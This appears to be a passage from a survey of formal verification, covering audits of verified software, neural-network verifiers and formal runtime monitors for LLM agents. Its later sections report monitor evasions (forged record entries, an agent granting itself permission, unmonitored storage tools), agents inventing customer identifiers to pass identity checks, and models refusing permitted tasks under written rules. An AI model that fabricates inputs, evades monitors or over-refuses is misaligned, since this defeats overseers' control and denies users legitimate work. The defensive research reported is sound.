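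In Vero, the benchmark of whole repositories, Ye and colleagues paste only the passages that an agent may edit into a fresh copy of the repository, so edits elsewhere have no effect. The grading software accepts only axioms on a fixed list. Rules and a language model then check for definitions that make a proof trivial or make the proved function different from the one that runs. The first two safeguards are mechanical and hard to get around. The language model can misjudge a new trick, so a person should still read any definitions the agent added.

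These safeguards protect the statement but don't check whether it was the right one. An honest agent that proves the vowel remover correct would pass all of them.

### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known audit of verified software and predates current AI systems. It examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several computers and has a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent in a defined sense. The team read the code, tested the systems with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the ordinary code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications.

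Many of the errors these audits found came from false assumptions. Chapar's proof was valid, but it assumed that the network delivers every message exactly once. The system sent its messages by a method that can lose or repeat them. An old update that arrived twice could overwrite a newer one, and a lost update could keep a server's users from ever seeing it and some of the later ones. A world model used to verify an AI system could also make false assumptions about the system's surroundings.

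Verdi's connecting code relied on wrong assumptions about what clients would send. It didn't allow for a line break inside the name of a data item, so a client could hide a second command there. The server carried out both commands, and later requests got each other's answers. Verdi also crashed when a client's request arrived in more than one piece.

Two of the bugs in IronFleet's verification tools could make an incorrect program appear verified, for example when the tools ran with incompatible libraries. A bug in Lean similarly allowed a short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to pass as valid. According to Trail of Bits, the bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

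Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no errors in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers agree, although they looked specifically for them. Unverified systems of the same kind, including mature ones, have many such errors. The connecting code typically had only a few hundred lines. The study left out the operating system and the hardware, so it can't show how often those fail.

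A 2026 fuzz test of lean-zip, the AI-written Lean version of the compression program zlib, had a similar result. Fuzz testing means running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to try to make it crash. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the test. According to the figures quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program's own code. The test did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need. It was a buffer overflow, which lets a program write outside its assigned memory.

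The clean record is weaker evidence for the value of the proofs than it seems. Lean manages memory automatically, so a Lean program without proofs would probably have few memory errors too. The overflow in the runtime could also affect other Lean programs, since they use the same runtime as lean-zip.

### The dispute over libcrux

In February 2026, a dispute began over how much had been proved about libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library that includes encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. In *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), Symbolic Software accused the library's maintainer, Cryspen (which its critics call CE Labs), of overstating what it had verified. Symbolic Software sells audits of cryptographic code, so it had an interest in the subject, but it published the faulty lines for anyone to check.

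Its first findings concerned unverified code. In a related library, a message counter could count only to about 4.3 billion. At that limit, the version developers use for testing would have stopped, but the released version silently returned the counter to zero and reused numbers that must never repeat, which can expose the messages. In another case, verified code correctly reported a damaged message, but the unverified code around it crashed instead of passing the report on. Symbolic Software also recalled a November 2025 bug that produced different keys from the same starting value on different processors. The cause was a substitute routine for processors that lack a certain instruction.

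Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He acknowledged that he had introduced the processor bug himself. But he argued that such bugs repeatedly turn up in unverified parts while large verified parts remain free of them, and that nobody had found one in libcrux's verified code. His main evidence was HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source, from which a tool generates 135,000 lines for use in products such as Firefox. In nine years, its developers twice found a mistake in a specification. More often, users found bugs in 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code.

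Symbolic Software took his statement as an invitation and answered with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*. One bug was a wrong constant in the specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key. To save space, ML-KEM squeezes numbers between 0 and 3,328 into d bits. To restore a number x, the program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round a division this way, one adds half the divisor first and then rounds down:

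*restored value = (3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ, rounded down.*

The specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down, and is correct for compressing the numbers, where the program divides by 3,329. With d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of the correct value, 0.

The program used the right formula, so a real attempt to prove that it met the specification would have failed, but no one made one. The build software accepted the proofs for this part of the library without checking them. It did the same for a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into one bit. Cryspen's documentation listed both parts as verified. Bhargavan had written that all the code must be verified again for every change, but Symbolic Software found that the automated runs never turned on the full check.

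Both sides can therefore claim to be partly right. In the two specification errors that Symbolic Software reported in ML-KEM, the running code was correct, so Bhargavan's claim about the code still held. But users had paid attention to the word "verified" because it implied a proof, and these parts had none. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), Symbolic Software's longer paper, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine of them in unverified code. One had caused decryption failures in Signal. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but says the two projects differ a lot in how they document their limits and whether they run their proofs.

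The tool that translates libcrux's code for the verifier is another part of the trusted base. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) shows that this tool can produce a model that differs from the program. For example, the model assumes that a program stops when a number becomes too large, which is true of test versions but not of released ones. The same difference caused the message counter to fail. Symbolic Software constructed five examples of such gaps, and the verifier fully accepted three of them. Because the examples were constructed, they show only what could go wrong in libcrux. Symbolic Software also found that the tool translates simple loops and arithmetic correctly.

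Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked its account and rejected its fixes, then adopted them a few days later. Bhargavan asked reviewers to be constructive and patient. Cryspen did repair much of the code. Symbolic Software (2026) noted fixes in March for two errors in a signature method, and Lutra Security's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026) records fixes for other errors, with a severity of 8.7 out of 10.

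### Do verified parts have fewer faults?

Supporters of verification make two claims in reply to such audits. They say that the verified parts contain very few faults, and that people can review a specification more easily than a program because it is shorter. The first claim holds up well:

| Software | Faults in specifications | Faults in proofs or tools | Faults in unverified code | Faults in verified code |
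|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| HACL*, nine years | 2 | none reported | most of the bugs | see below |
| Cryspen's libraries | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| lean-zip | not tested | not tested | 2 | 0 |

In HACL*, the supporting code is about 1.3% as long as the generated code, yet it produced most of the bugs. Reviewers may find more bugs in unverified code partly because developers tell them to look there. Such directions can't explain the result of Fonseca and colleagues, who spent months looking in the verified part.

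A comparison of programs that implement Raft, a method by which servers agree on the order of commands, also favours verification. Raft has a formal specification, but most companies write their programs by hand without proving that they follow it. The testing company Antithesis found bugs that broke Raft's central guarantee in every such program it tested, including widely used ones. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* warns that even with a verified design, a program is only as solid as its authors' assumptions, and that formal specifications are rarely complete, but adds that there would be far more bugs without a formal design. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs of this kind in Verdi, which implements Raft with a proof about the code itself. The bugs they did find were in the connecting code, and such bugs can also crash a server.

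The evidence for the second claim is weaker. Half of CLEVER's specifications were wrong, even though each describes only a single function. Reviewers can easily overlook a missing bracket or an "and" in place of an "if". The wrong constant on a single line of ML-KEM's specification went unnoticed from August 2024 until February 2026. Specifications in long use may be much better, as HACL*'s record suggests, but an agent that writes new software needs new specifications.

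Letting AI systems write those specifications might help. By the agents' own judgement, only 2 of the 161 specifications Claude wrote with instructions were wrong, compared with 80 of the human ones. But Sosso and colleagues found many more errors when they asked for several readings of each problem. An agent that writes both the specification and the program can also carry the same misunderstanding into both.

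Writing a program and its specification separately helps expose errors. The ML-KEM program and its specification disagreed, so checking the proof would have revealed the error. In HACL*, the code had followed the two mistaken specifications, and the developers had to change both the code and the proofs. CLEVER's agents could see the specification while writing the program, so they too could fit the program to a mistake.

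A company could instead have a second agent write its own specification from the same description and try to prove the two equivalent. In the CLEVER audit, a typical attempt by Claude cost about $0.25 for a specification and just over $1 for a proof. As with N-version programming, the second specification sometimes repeats the first one's mistake, which happened in three of the agents' runs. When the two specifications differ because the description was ambiguous, someone who knows the program's purpose has to choose between them.

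## Proofs about neural networks themselves

An auditor can read a program's source code and compare it with the specification. A neural network has only weights, so engineers treat it as one large formula and prove a statement about its inputs and outputs:

*for every input x in region A, the output N(x) lies in region B.*

For a collision-avoidance network, A could contain every situation in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead, and B could contain every output except "no need to turn". For an image classifier, A usually contains all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a set amount in each pixel, and B contains the outputs in which the photograph's correct label scores highest.

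### A network with two units

Most networks in this field consist of rectified linear units. Such a unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The following network, adapted from an example in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), has two of them. Its input x is another aircraft's position to the left or right, between −1 and 1 kilometre:

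*a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b.*

The output y is the sideways distance. An engineer wants to prove that it never exceeds 1.5.

Interval propagation computes the range of possible values layer by layer. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, which gives a range of 0 to 2 for their sum. That range is too wide to prove the claim, even though the claim is true, because interval propagation treats a and b as independent when one of them is always 0.

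Splitting on the first unit fixes this. If x is at least 0, then a = x and b = 0, so y is at most 1. If x is negative, then a = 0 and b = −x, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

A verifier can sometimes avoid the split by keeping x in the calculation. Between −1 and 1, a is never above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and b is never above (1 − x)/2. When we add the two, x cancels:

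*y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.*

In a network with many layers, the gaps between these lines and the units' true outputs add up, so the verifier usually still has to split on some units.

### Why exact verification can take so long

Splitting on each of n units produces up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Verifiers skip most of these because fixing a few units often determines many others, just as fixing *a* determined *b*.

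Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of networks with rectified linear units is NP-complete. It is therefore as hard as a large class of search problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast, and no such method exists unless P = NP. The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzles that Es-sebbani and colleagues gave to language models, each statement had two alternatives, and an ordinary program solves those quickly. With three alternatives, the puzzles are NP-complete. Let p, q and r be 1 for each person who comes and 0 for each who stays home. "Anna, Ben or Carl comes" then turns into

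*1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r),*

which is 1 if anyone comes and 0 if nobody does. A network can add up one such term per statement, with a few extra units to rule out fractions. Proving that its output never reaches the number of statements means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

An exact method would always finish given enough time, because Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single pass through a network. But it may take longer than anyone can wait, so in practice engineers set a time limit and get a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

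### What each method gives up

Solver-based search is exact but slow. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, temporarily allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent, corrects them step by step, and splits into cases only for units that need repeated correction. On eight simple properties, the general-purpose solver Z3 reached no answer within the four hours allowed for each, while Reluplex took at most 93 seconds per property.

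Bound propagation with branching uses straight lines like those above and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. It runs well on graphics processors and handles much larger networks, but it may run out of time before the bounds are tight enough. The leading program of this kind is α,β-CROWN.

Randomized smoothing needs only a network's outputs, so it works at any size. A program adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes a majority vote. If the winning label has a probability p above one half under noise of standard deviation σ, the vote stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

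*σ × Φ⁻¹(p),*

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The program can only estimate p, however. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the 3/n rule gives a p of at least 99.7% with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the vote then tolerates changes of up to about 0.69. This guarantee is statistical and covers the vote, not the original network. The noise also costs accuracy, and every answer takes a thousand runs.

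### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 networks of 300 units each, totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five options: carry on, or turn weakly or strongly to either side. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so a dangerous region could lie between the tested points.

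For 42 of the networks, Katz and colleagues proved that "carry on" is never rated best in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Another property took 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. They also found an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table, which confirmed a problem seen in simulations.

Thirty-five networks failed a further property, which required that "carry on" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The team later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour their previous recommendation. The proof attempt had therefore revealed that the specification was too strict.

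These checks have since become routine. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks in the annual VNN-COMP competition, many in a few seconds. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* explains how to run the checks in commercial engineering software.

### How far verifiers have come

The competition's main track had 13 verifiers and 3,373 tasks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the tasks. Its results varied widely between types of network:

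| Networks | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Power grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
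| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on its type and on how much its input can vary, as well as on its size. The VGG16 tasks were manageable partly because some of them let only a single pixel vary. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are hard to verify even when tiny, because they multiply computed values by each other, and straight lines approximate products poorly.

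Vibecheck came second, with 92%. Its developers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write it over two months, and the organisers found no wrong verdicts from it.

### When the verifier is wrong

Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one verdict that the organisers counted as wrong, either because it was false or because it lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 of these, partly because of a bug in how it recorded counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and even α,β-CROWN gave one.

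Some false proofs probably went unnoticed. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they recognise a false proof only when another verifier finds a counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But the designers of that benchmark had removed most tasks with known counterexamples. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) warned in their report on the previous competition that the benchmark might therefore not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong verdicts on other benchmarks.

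Because of rounding, the same counterexample can break a property on one computer and not on another, so in 2025 the organisers scored the results twice. They counted 62 wrong verdicts when a counterexample had to break the property exactly, and 495 when they allowed an error of one millionth. Most of the 495 came from SobolBox, which relies on sampling and doesn't claim to be sound. Without SobolBox, the count still rose from 7 to 58.

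In Lean, a small kernel can settle such disputes by checking the proof. Proof assistants can't easily do the same for neural networks, because just writing a network down in a proof assistant may crash the program (Daggitt, 2026). Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check. Until then, anyone relying on a proof about a network has to trust the whole verifier, which is larger than Lean's kernel.

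### Controllers with a stability certificate

A controller acts repeatedly, so engineers want to know where its actions lead over time. They can use a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of the system a number, much like an energy. If the number is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and always falling as the system moves, the system settles at the target. For example, if a controller halves a drone's distance d from its landing point every second, d² is a Lyapunov function because it falls to a quarter of its value every second.

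It is hard to find a function whose value is always positive and falls as the system runs, at least for a realistic system. *New AI systems are teaching machines to verifiably function safely*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes how Jun Liu's group at the University of Waterloo trains a neural network to propose one. A solver then looks for a state in which the value isn't positive or doesn't fall, and if there is none, the function is valid. The group handled systems with up to 20 dimensions by verifying parts separately and combining the results.

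In VNN-COMP, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 stability tasks for the drone controller. But the benchmark models the drone's motion with another small network, trained to approximate the equations for a drone moving in two dimensions. The proofs therefore apply to that approximation and may not hold for a real drone.

### Proofs about small transformers

Region A can also be every possible input if the aim is to prove how often a network is right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can try all of the roughly 16.8 million inputs, which proves an average accuracy of 99.9%. Trying every input is impossible for larger models, so the team looked for shorter proofs based on how the models work.

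The researchers found that a model gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies the number with the most weight. Using only part of this explanation, they proved that a model that is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, is also right on the others. That proof took about four million times less computation and guaranteed 95% accuracy. Shorter proofs, which used the full explanation, guaranteed at most about 70%.

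The guarantee drops because the explanation is only approximately true. Each simplification leaves a small error without a known pattern, and a proof has to account for the worst way these errors could combine. In practice they may largely cancel out, but nobody has a short proof that they do. This is a serious obstacle to proofs about larger models, because errors could build up further with more layers.

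*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to grade explanations of a network, since a better explanation allows a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee. For now, grading explanations is probably more useful than the guarantees themselves. Wu and colleagues and Jaburi and colleagues have also used the method.

### The distance to large language models

The largest open language models have a trillion weights or more, over ten million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. They also run once for every token, so a proof about a 1,000-token answer would have to cover 1,000 passes through the network. Better verifiers and faster computers may narrow this gap, but they won't define the two regions that a proof needs.

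Region A is easy to define for images, because a small change to every pixel leaves the meaning intact. It is harder to define for text, where adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction. In the competition's closest task to language, networks with about 4,000 weights classify sentences. A separate program turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers a box around the numbers for a set of rewordings. The proof doesn't cover that program, or rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence.

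Region B is even harder to define. In ACAS Xu, it is a condition on five scores. Nobody has written such a condition for "truthful" or "harmless" text. Whether "the goods arrived on Tuesday" is true depends on what happened at the warehouse, and the same chemical instructions may help one person clean a house and another poison someone. Engineers could define "harmless" as whatever a second network accepts, but the proof would then inherit the second network's mistakes. Some narrow rules can be stated formally, such as never printing a particular password. But ordinary software can enforce those by checking the model's output, so a proof about the weights would add little.

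### Where such proofs can support autonomous use

These proofs are most useful for small controllers with few inputs, because engineers can state the requirements in physical quantities such as distance and speed, and a proof can cover the whole operating range. However, ACAS Xu was a prototype, and the competition evaluates verifiers rather than deployed systems.

Proofs about perception networks cover much less. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the camera may move by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 tasks. No verifier proved any of the 45 traffic-sign tasks. Training networks to be easier to verify helps, but it lowers their accuracy. A leading network trained this way provably keeps the right label for only 35% of small photographs when each colour value may vary by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Without noise, it labels just 57%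 correctly.

Within those limits, a proof can protect against sensor noise and slight tampering, but not against unfamiliar scenes. Such a proof would not have prevented Waymo's two collisions with the towed pickup truck, because no small change to the pixels of an ordinary traffic scene produces an image of a truck being towed backwards.

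## Experiments with formal rules that check an agent's actions

Engineers can't yet prove much about the weights of a large language model, but they can use a runtime monitor to check each action the model requests against formal rules.

Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues surveyed, 15 check a plan against formal rules before the agent starts, eight check actions during the run, and six examine the record afterwards. Checking in advance suits agents with a fixed workflow. One system, AgentProof, examined 18 such workflows, and 55% failed a rule about human approval. But most agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete plan to check. Another system, ProbGuard, uses past behaviour to estimate how likely an agent is to break a rule soon. It reduced unsafe behaviour by household agents by 65%, but it can't guarantee that any particular action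 is safe. That guarantee requires a monitor that checks each action just before it takes effect.

### A refund rule, from English to a verdict

Suppose a shop has the rule "no refund unless the customer's identity was checked earlier in the session". In temporal logic, it becomes

*for every customer c: (¬refund(c)) W verified(c),*

which has the same form as the invoice agent's rule "never pay before approval". A monitor can use an equivalent version that refers only to the past:

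*whenever refund(c) happens, verified(c) happened at an earlier step.*

To apply it, the monitor keeps a list of verified customers, which is empty when the session starts:

| Step | Requested action | List before the step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up an order by customer 17 | empty | allow |
| 2 | check customer 17's identity (the postcode is wrong) | empty | allow |
| 3 | refund customer 17 | empty | block |
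| 4 | check customer 17's identity (the postcode is right) | empty | allow |
| 5 | refund customer 17 | 17 | allow |

At step 3, customer 17 isn't on the list, so the monitor blocks the refund and returns the reason to the model. The model repeats the identity check, which succeeds at step 4, and the refund goes through at step 5. A slightly looser rule would allow refunds that should be blocked. If the rule required only that an identity check had taken place, the refund at step 3 would go through despite the failed check at step 2. If it required a successful check but not one for the same customer, the check at step 4 would permit refunds to anyone.

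*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) turns rules of this kind into small state machines. Its example also limits refunds to $42, so the monitor rejects a $50 refund even after approval. Rules about what must happen later are harder to enforce. If the shop requires a confirmation after every refund, no single action breaks the rule, because the confirmation could still come. The monitor can only remind the agent, and record a failure if the session ends without a confirmation.

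### Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, apply rules while the model is still writing its request. The rule language of their system, Agent-C, has five basic forms. *Before* requires an earlier action, *After* requires a later one, *Seq* requires two actions in a given order, *Forall* restricts every use of a tool, and *Exists* requires at least one use. Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which can refer to individual steps, orders and customers. The refund rule would become

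*for every step t: if the agent refunds order o at t, then at some earlier step t′ an identity check returned the owner of o.*

Agent-C looks up the owner in the shop's database, so checking one customer's identity doesn't permit a refund on another customer's order.

When the model requests an action, Agent-C adds it to the record and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If the model requests a refund without an earlier identity check, no later step can fix the violation, so Agent-C discards the request. With an open model, it can then go back to where the tool's name began and have the model write something else, but with a closed model such as GPT-5, it has to send the whole prompt again. After a set number of failed attempts, it gives the model an error message. Agent-C accepts an action only if the solver confirms that the rules can still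 be satisfied, so a solver timeout may block a legitimate refund but can't let a forbidden one through.

Kamath and colleagues proved that if the record satisfied the rules before an accepted action, it still satisfies them afterwards. They then tested Agent-C three times on each of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench:

| Model and tasks | Kept all rules without Agent-C | Task success without Agent-C | Task success with Agent-C |
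|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

With Agent-C, the agents followed the rules in 100% of runs, as the theorem predicts. This mainly confirms that the software works as designed. Agent-C also prevented all harm in 34 scenarios where the customer wanted something the policy forbids. That follows from the first result, because Kamath and colleagues counted harm only when the agent broke a rule. Without monitoring, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in 5 of the 17 retail scenarios, even though its instructions included the policy.

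Task success rose with Agent-C in all six comparisons. A task counted as a success only if the agent also kept the rules, so part of the gain may come from tasks that the unmonitored agent finished by breaking a rule. But success rates would have fallen if Agent-C had often left agents stuck. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C raised the average task time from 333 to 480 seconds, an increase of 44%.

### How much useful work a monitor blocks

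Xiao and colleagues compared a formal monitor with the two usual alternatives, which are to put the rules in the model's instructions or to have a second model judge each action. They used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields such as banking and healthcare. Some of the tasks are permitted and others forbidden. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
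|---|---|---|---|
| no rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| rules in the instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| second model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| formal monitor | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

Given written instructions, the model refused too many permitted tasks, especially those with many conditions. When tasks had ten or more conditions, it completed only 18% of the permitted ones, while the monitored agent completed at least 77%. With a weaker model, written instructions blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, but the monitor still blocked 98%. Two of the three authors work for Sponsio Labs, and their monitor grew out of the company's software. SOPBench also supplies its conditions in a structured form that converts easily into rules, so the experiment doesn't test how well anyone can formalise an ordinary policy document.

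*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reported much worse results on τ-bench. Its checker was a language model instructed to reject violations, not a formal monitor, and its agents used two small open models. In the retail tasks, the checker caught 94% of the forbidden actions that GPT-OSS-20B proposed, but the agent completed only 0.6% of the tasks without a violation. The agent completed about 21% of the tasks with or without the checker, although the paper's title suggests that checking lowered success. Without the checker, every task it completed involved a violation. The clearest drawback of checking was that the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

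Most of the violations came from made-up identifiers, which the agent used in 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent entered an invented name and postcode into the identity check, which accepted them. The simple refund rule would then have allowed a refund, because an identity check had succeeded. Agent-C's stricter rule also requires the identity to match the owner of the order. Sah and colleagues propose another safeguard, a program that rejects any identifier that didn't appear earlier in the session.

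### Formal monitoring of recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (October 2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues examined how well general rules recognise attacks, in which an outsider tries to steer an agent into harmful actions. They replayed recorded runs from existing benchmarks through MonPoly, an established monitor for temporal logic, and didn't run any agents themselves. Their five rules require approval before an agent deletes something, turns off a protection, moves money, sends data out or changes settings.

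The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) in the AgentDojo benchmark and 347 of 483 attacks (71.8%) in the STAC benchmark. They also flagged 36 of AgentDojo's 123 harmless runs (29.3%). If one run in a hundred were a successful attack and the rest were harmless, the rules would raise about 41 false alarms for every attack they flagged at these AgentDojo rates. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules good enough to select runs for human review, but not to block actions.

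The main problem was that the records lacked information needed to check the rules. None of AgentDojo's 6,899 runs contains an approval, because the user writes a single message at the start and no one can approve an action after that. The monitor therefore flagged every action of the listed types, as a simple keyword list would have done. None of the three benchmarks in the study records the time of an action, so the team had to write its own records to test a rule such as "consent within the last 24 hours".

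Benchmarks could include this information. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. However, τ-bench doesn't label attacks. Kekatos and colleagues propose a record format with twelve fields, including the time, an approval number and the state before and after each action.

A rule that used more of the record flagged a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's data. In the banking tasks, this reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of the 25 harmless runs, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. However, outsiders can write some of the text in a record, and adding one false entry made the monitor treat an unknown recipient as known in 94% of the runs it had flagged. The team fixed this by making the monitor accept only the results of lookups that the agent had actually made, and detection stayed the same.

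A monitor also depends on the software that sorts tool calls into types. An early version of the study's software counted some unrelated Slack functions as approvals because it searched their names for the letters "ack". Correcting this and a similar mistake raised the detection rate in AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

### Rules for defence staff work

Some rules depend on location and the meaning of a text as well as the order of events. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026), the same group's second study, combines monitors for all three. In one example, an agent plans a medical evacuation flight under a protective emblem. The flight may cross the front line, and staff may amend its load list, but the flight must not cross under the emblem if the amended list mentions ammunition. To block the crossing,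 the system has to check where the aircraft is, whether it received the emblem earlier, and what the free text of the list means.

Rules about place need their own monitor, partly because a first-order temporal formula fixed in advance can't express all of them. One such rule forbids medical records from reaching certain servers through any chain of open connections. The formula can follow chains only up to a limited length, so it can't express this rule for networks of every size.

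Each monitor alone missed seven of the nine violations the team had designed, and the best pair missed three. All three together stopped eight, and they stopped all nine when the system also refused actions on suspicion. The text monitor is only a list of suspicious words, so rephrasing could defeat it.

The team then simulated 400 missions with a planner that didn't have the rules on sharing records. Without monitors, all 400 missions delivered the medical record, but 77% broke a rule. With monitors, none broke a rule and 85% delivered the record. The monitors refused an action in 308 missions, and in 248 of these the planner then found a permitted way to deliver the record. In the other 60, no permitted destination was within reach, so in this simulation the monitors prevented only deliveries that the rules forbade.

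That planner was an ordinary program that always responded sensibly to a refusal. In a small test with the language model Llama 3.2 3B, the monitors reduced violations under attack from 6 of 12 missions to none. But they refused an average of 4.6 requests per mission when there was no attack.

Kekatos and colleagues also found two ways around their own monitors. Three tools could store a medical record without triggering the check on its location. The agent could also use the tool that grants permission to release a record, so it gave itself permission and satisfied the rule. The team now tests every tool that can store records and has the monitor ignore permissions that come from the agent. Agent-C may have a similar weakness. Its agents use a tool to record a customer's confirmation, so the monitor can't detect a false confirmation unless something else checks the conversation.

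### Turning written policy into logic

A monitor enforces the formal rule even when it differs from the intended policy, so mistaken specifications are a problem here, as they are in verified software. Kamath and colleagues' paper contains a likely example. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The researchers' formal version, which they call a faithful translation, accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", without checking that the card belongs to the customer. Unless the refund tool checks this itself, an agent could send the money to someone else's card and still score 100%.

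They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the policy text. An agent did exactly as well with these rules as with the handwritten ones. However, they tried this with only one policy and tested the generated rules only on ordinary requests, where an overly permissive rule would rarely cause a visible error.

The few measured error rates are high, though they come from older models. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Of its translations, 96.1% were valid in form, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Current models probably do much better, and a single rule is usually simpler than a whole task description. Still, software catches errors of form immediately, but a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning can go into use unnoticed.

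Xiao and colleagues translate each rule back into English so that a person can review it, which means the review depends on how accurate the translation is. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) found in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* that language models explain access rules fluently but imprecisely. On the hardest part of their user study, people who reviewed a change to such rules were right only 39% of the time, compared with 93% when they used a tool that computes which requests a policy allows and checks its own description against those requests.

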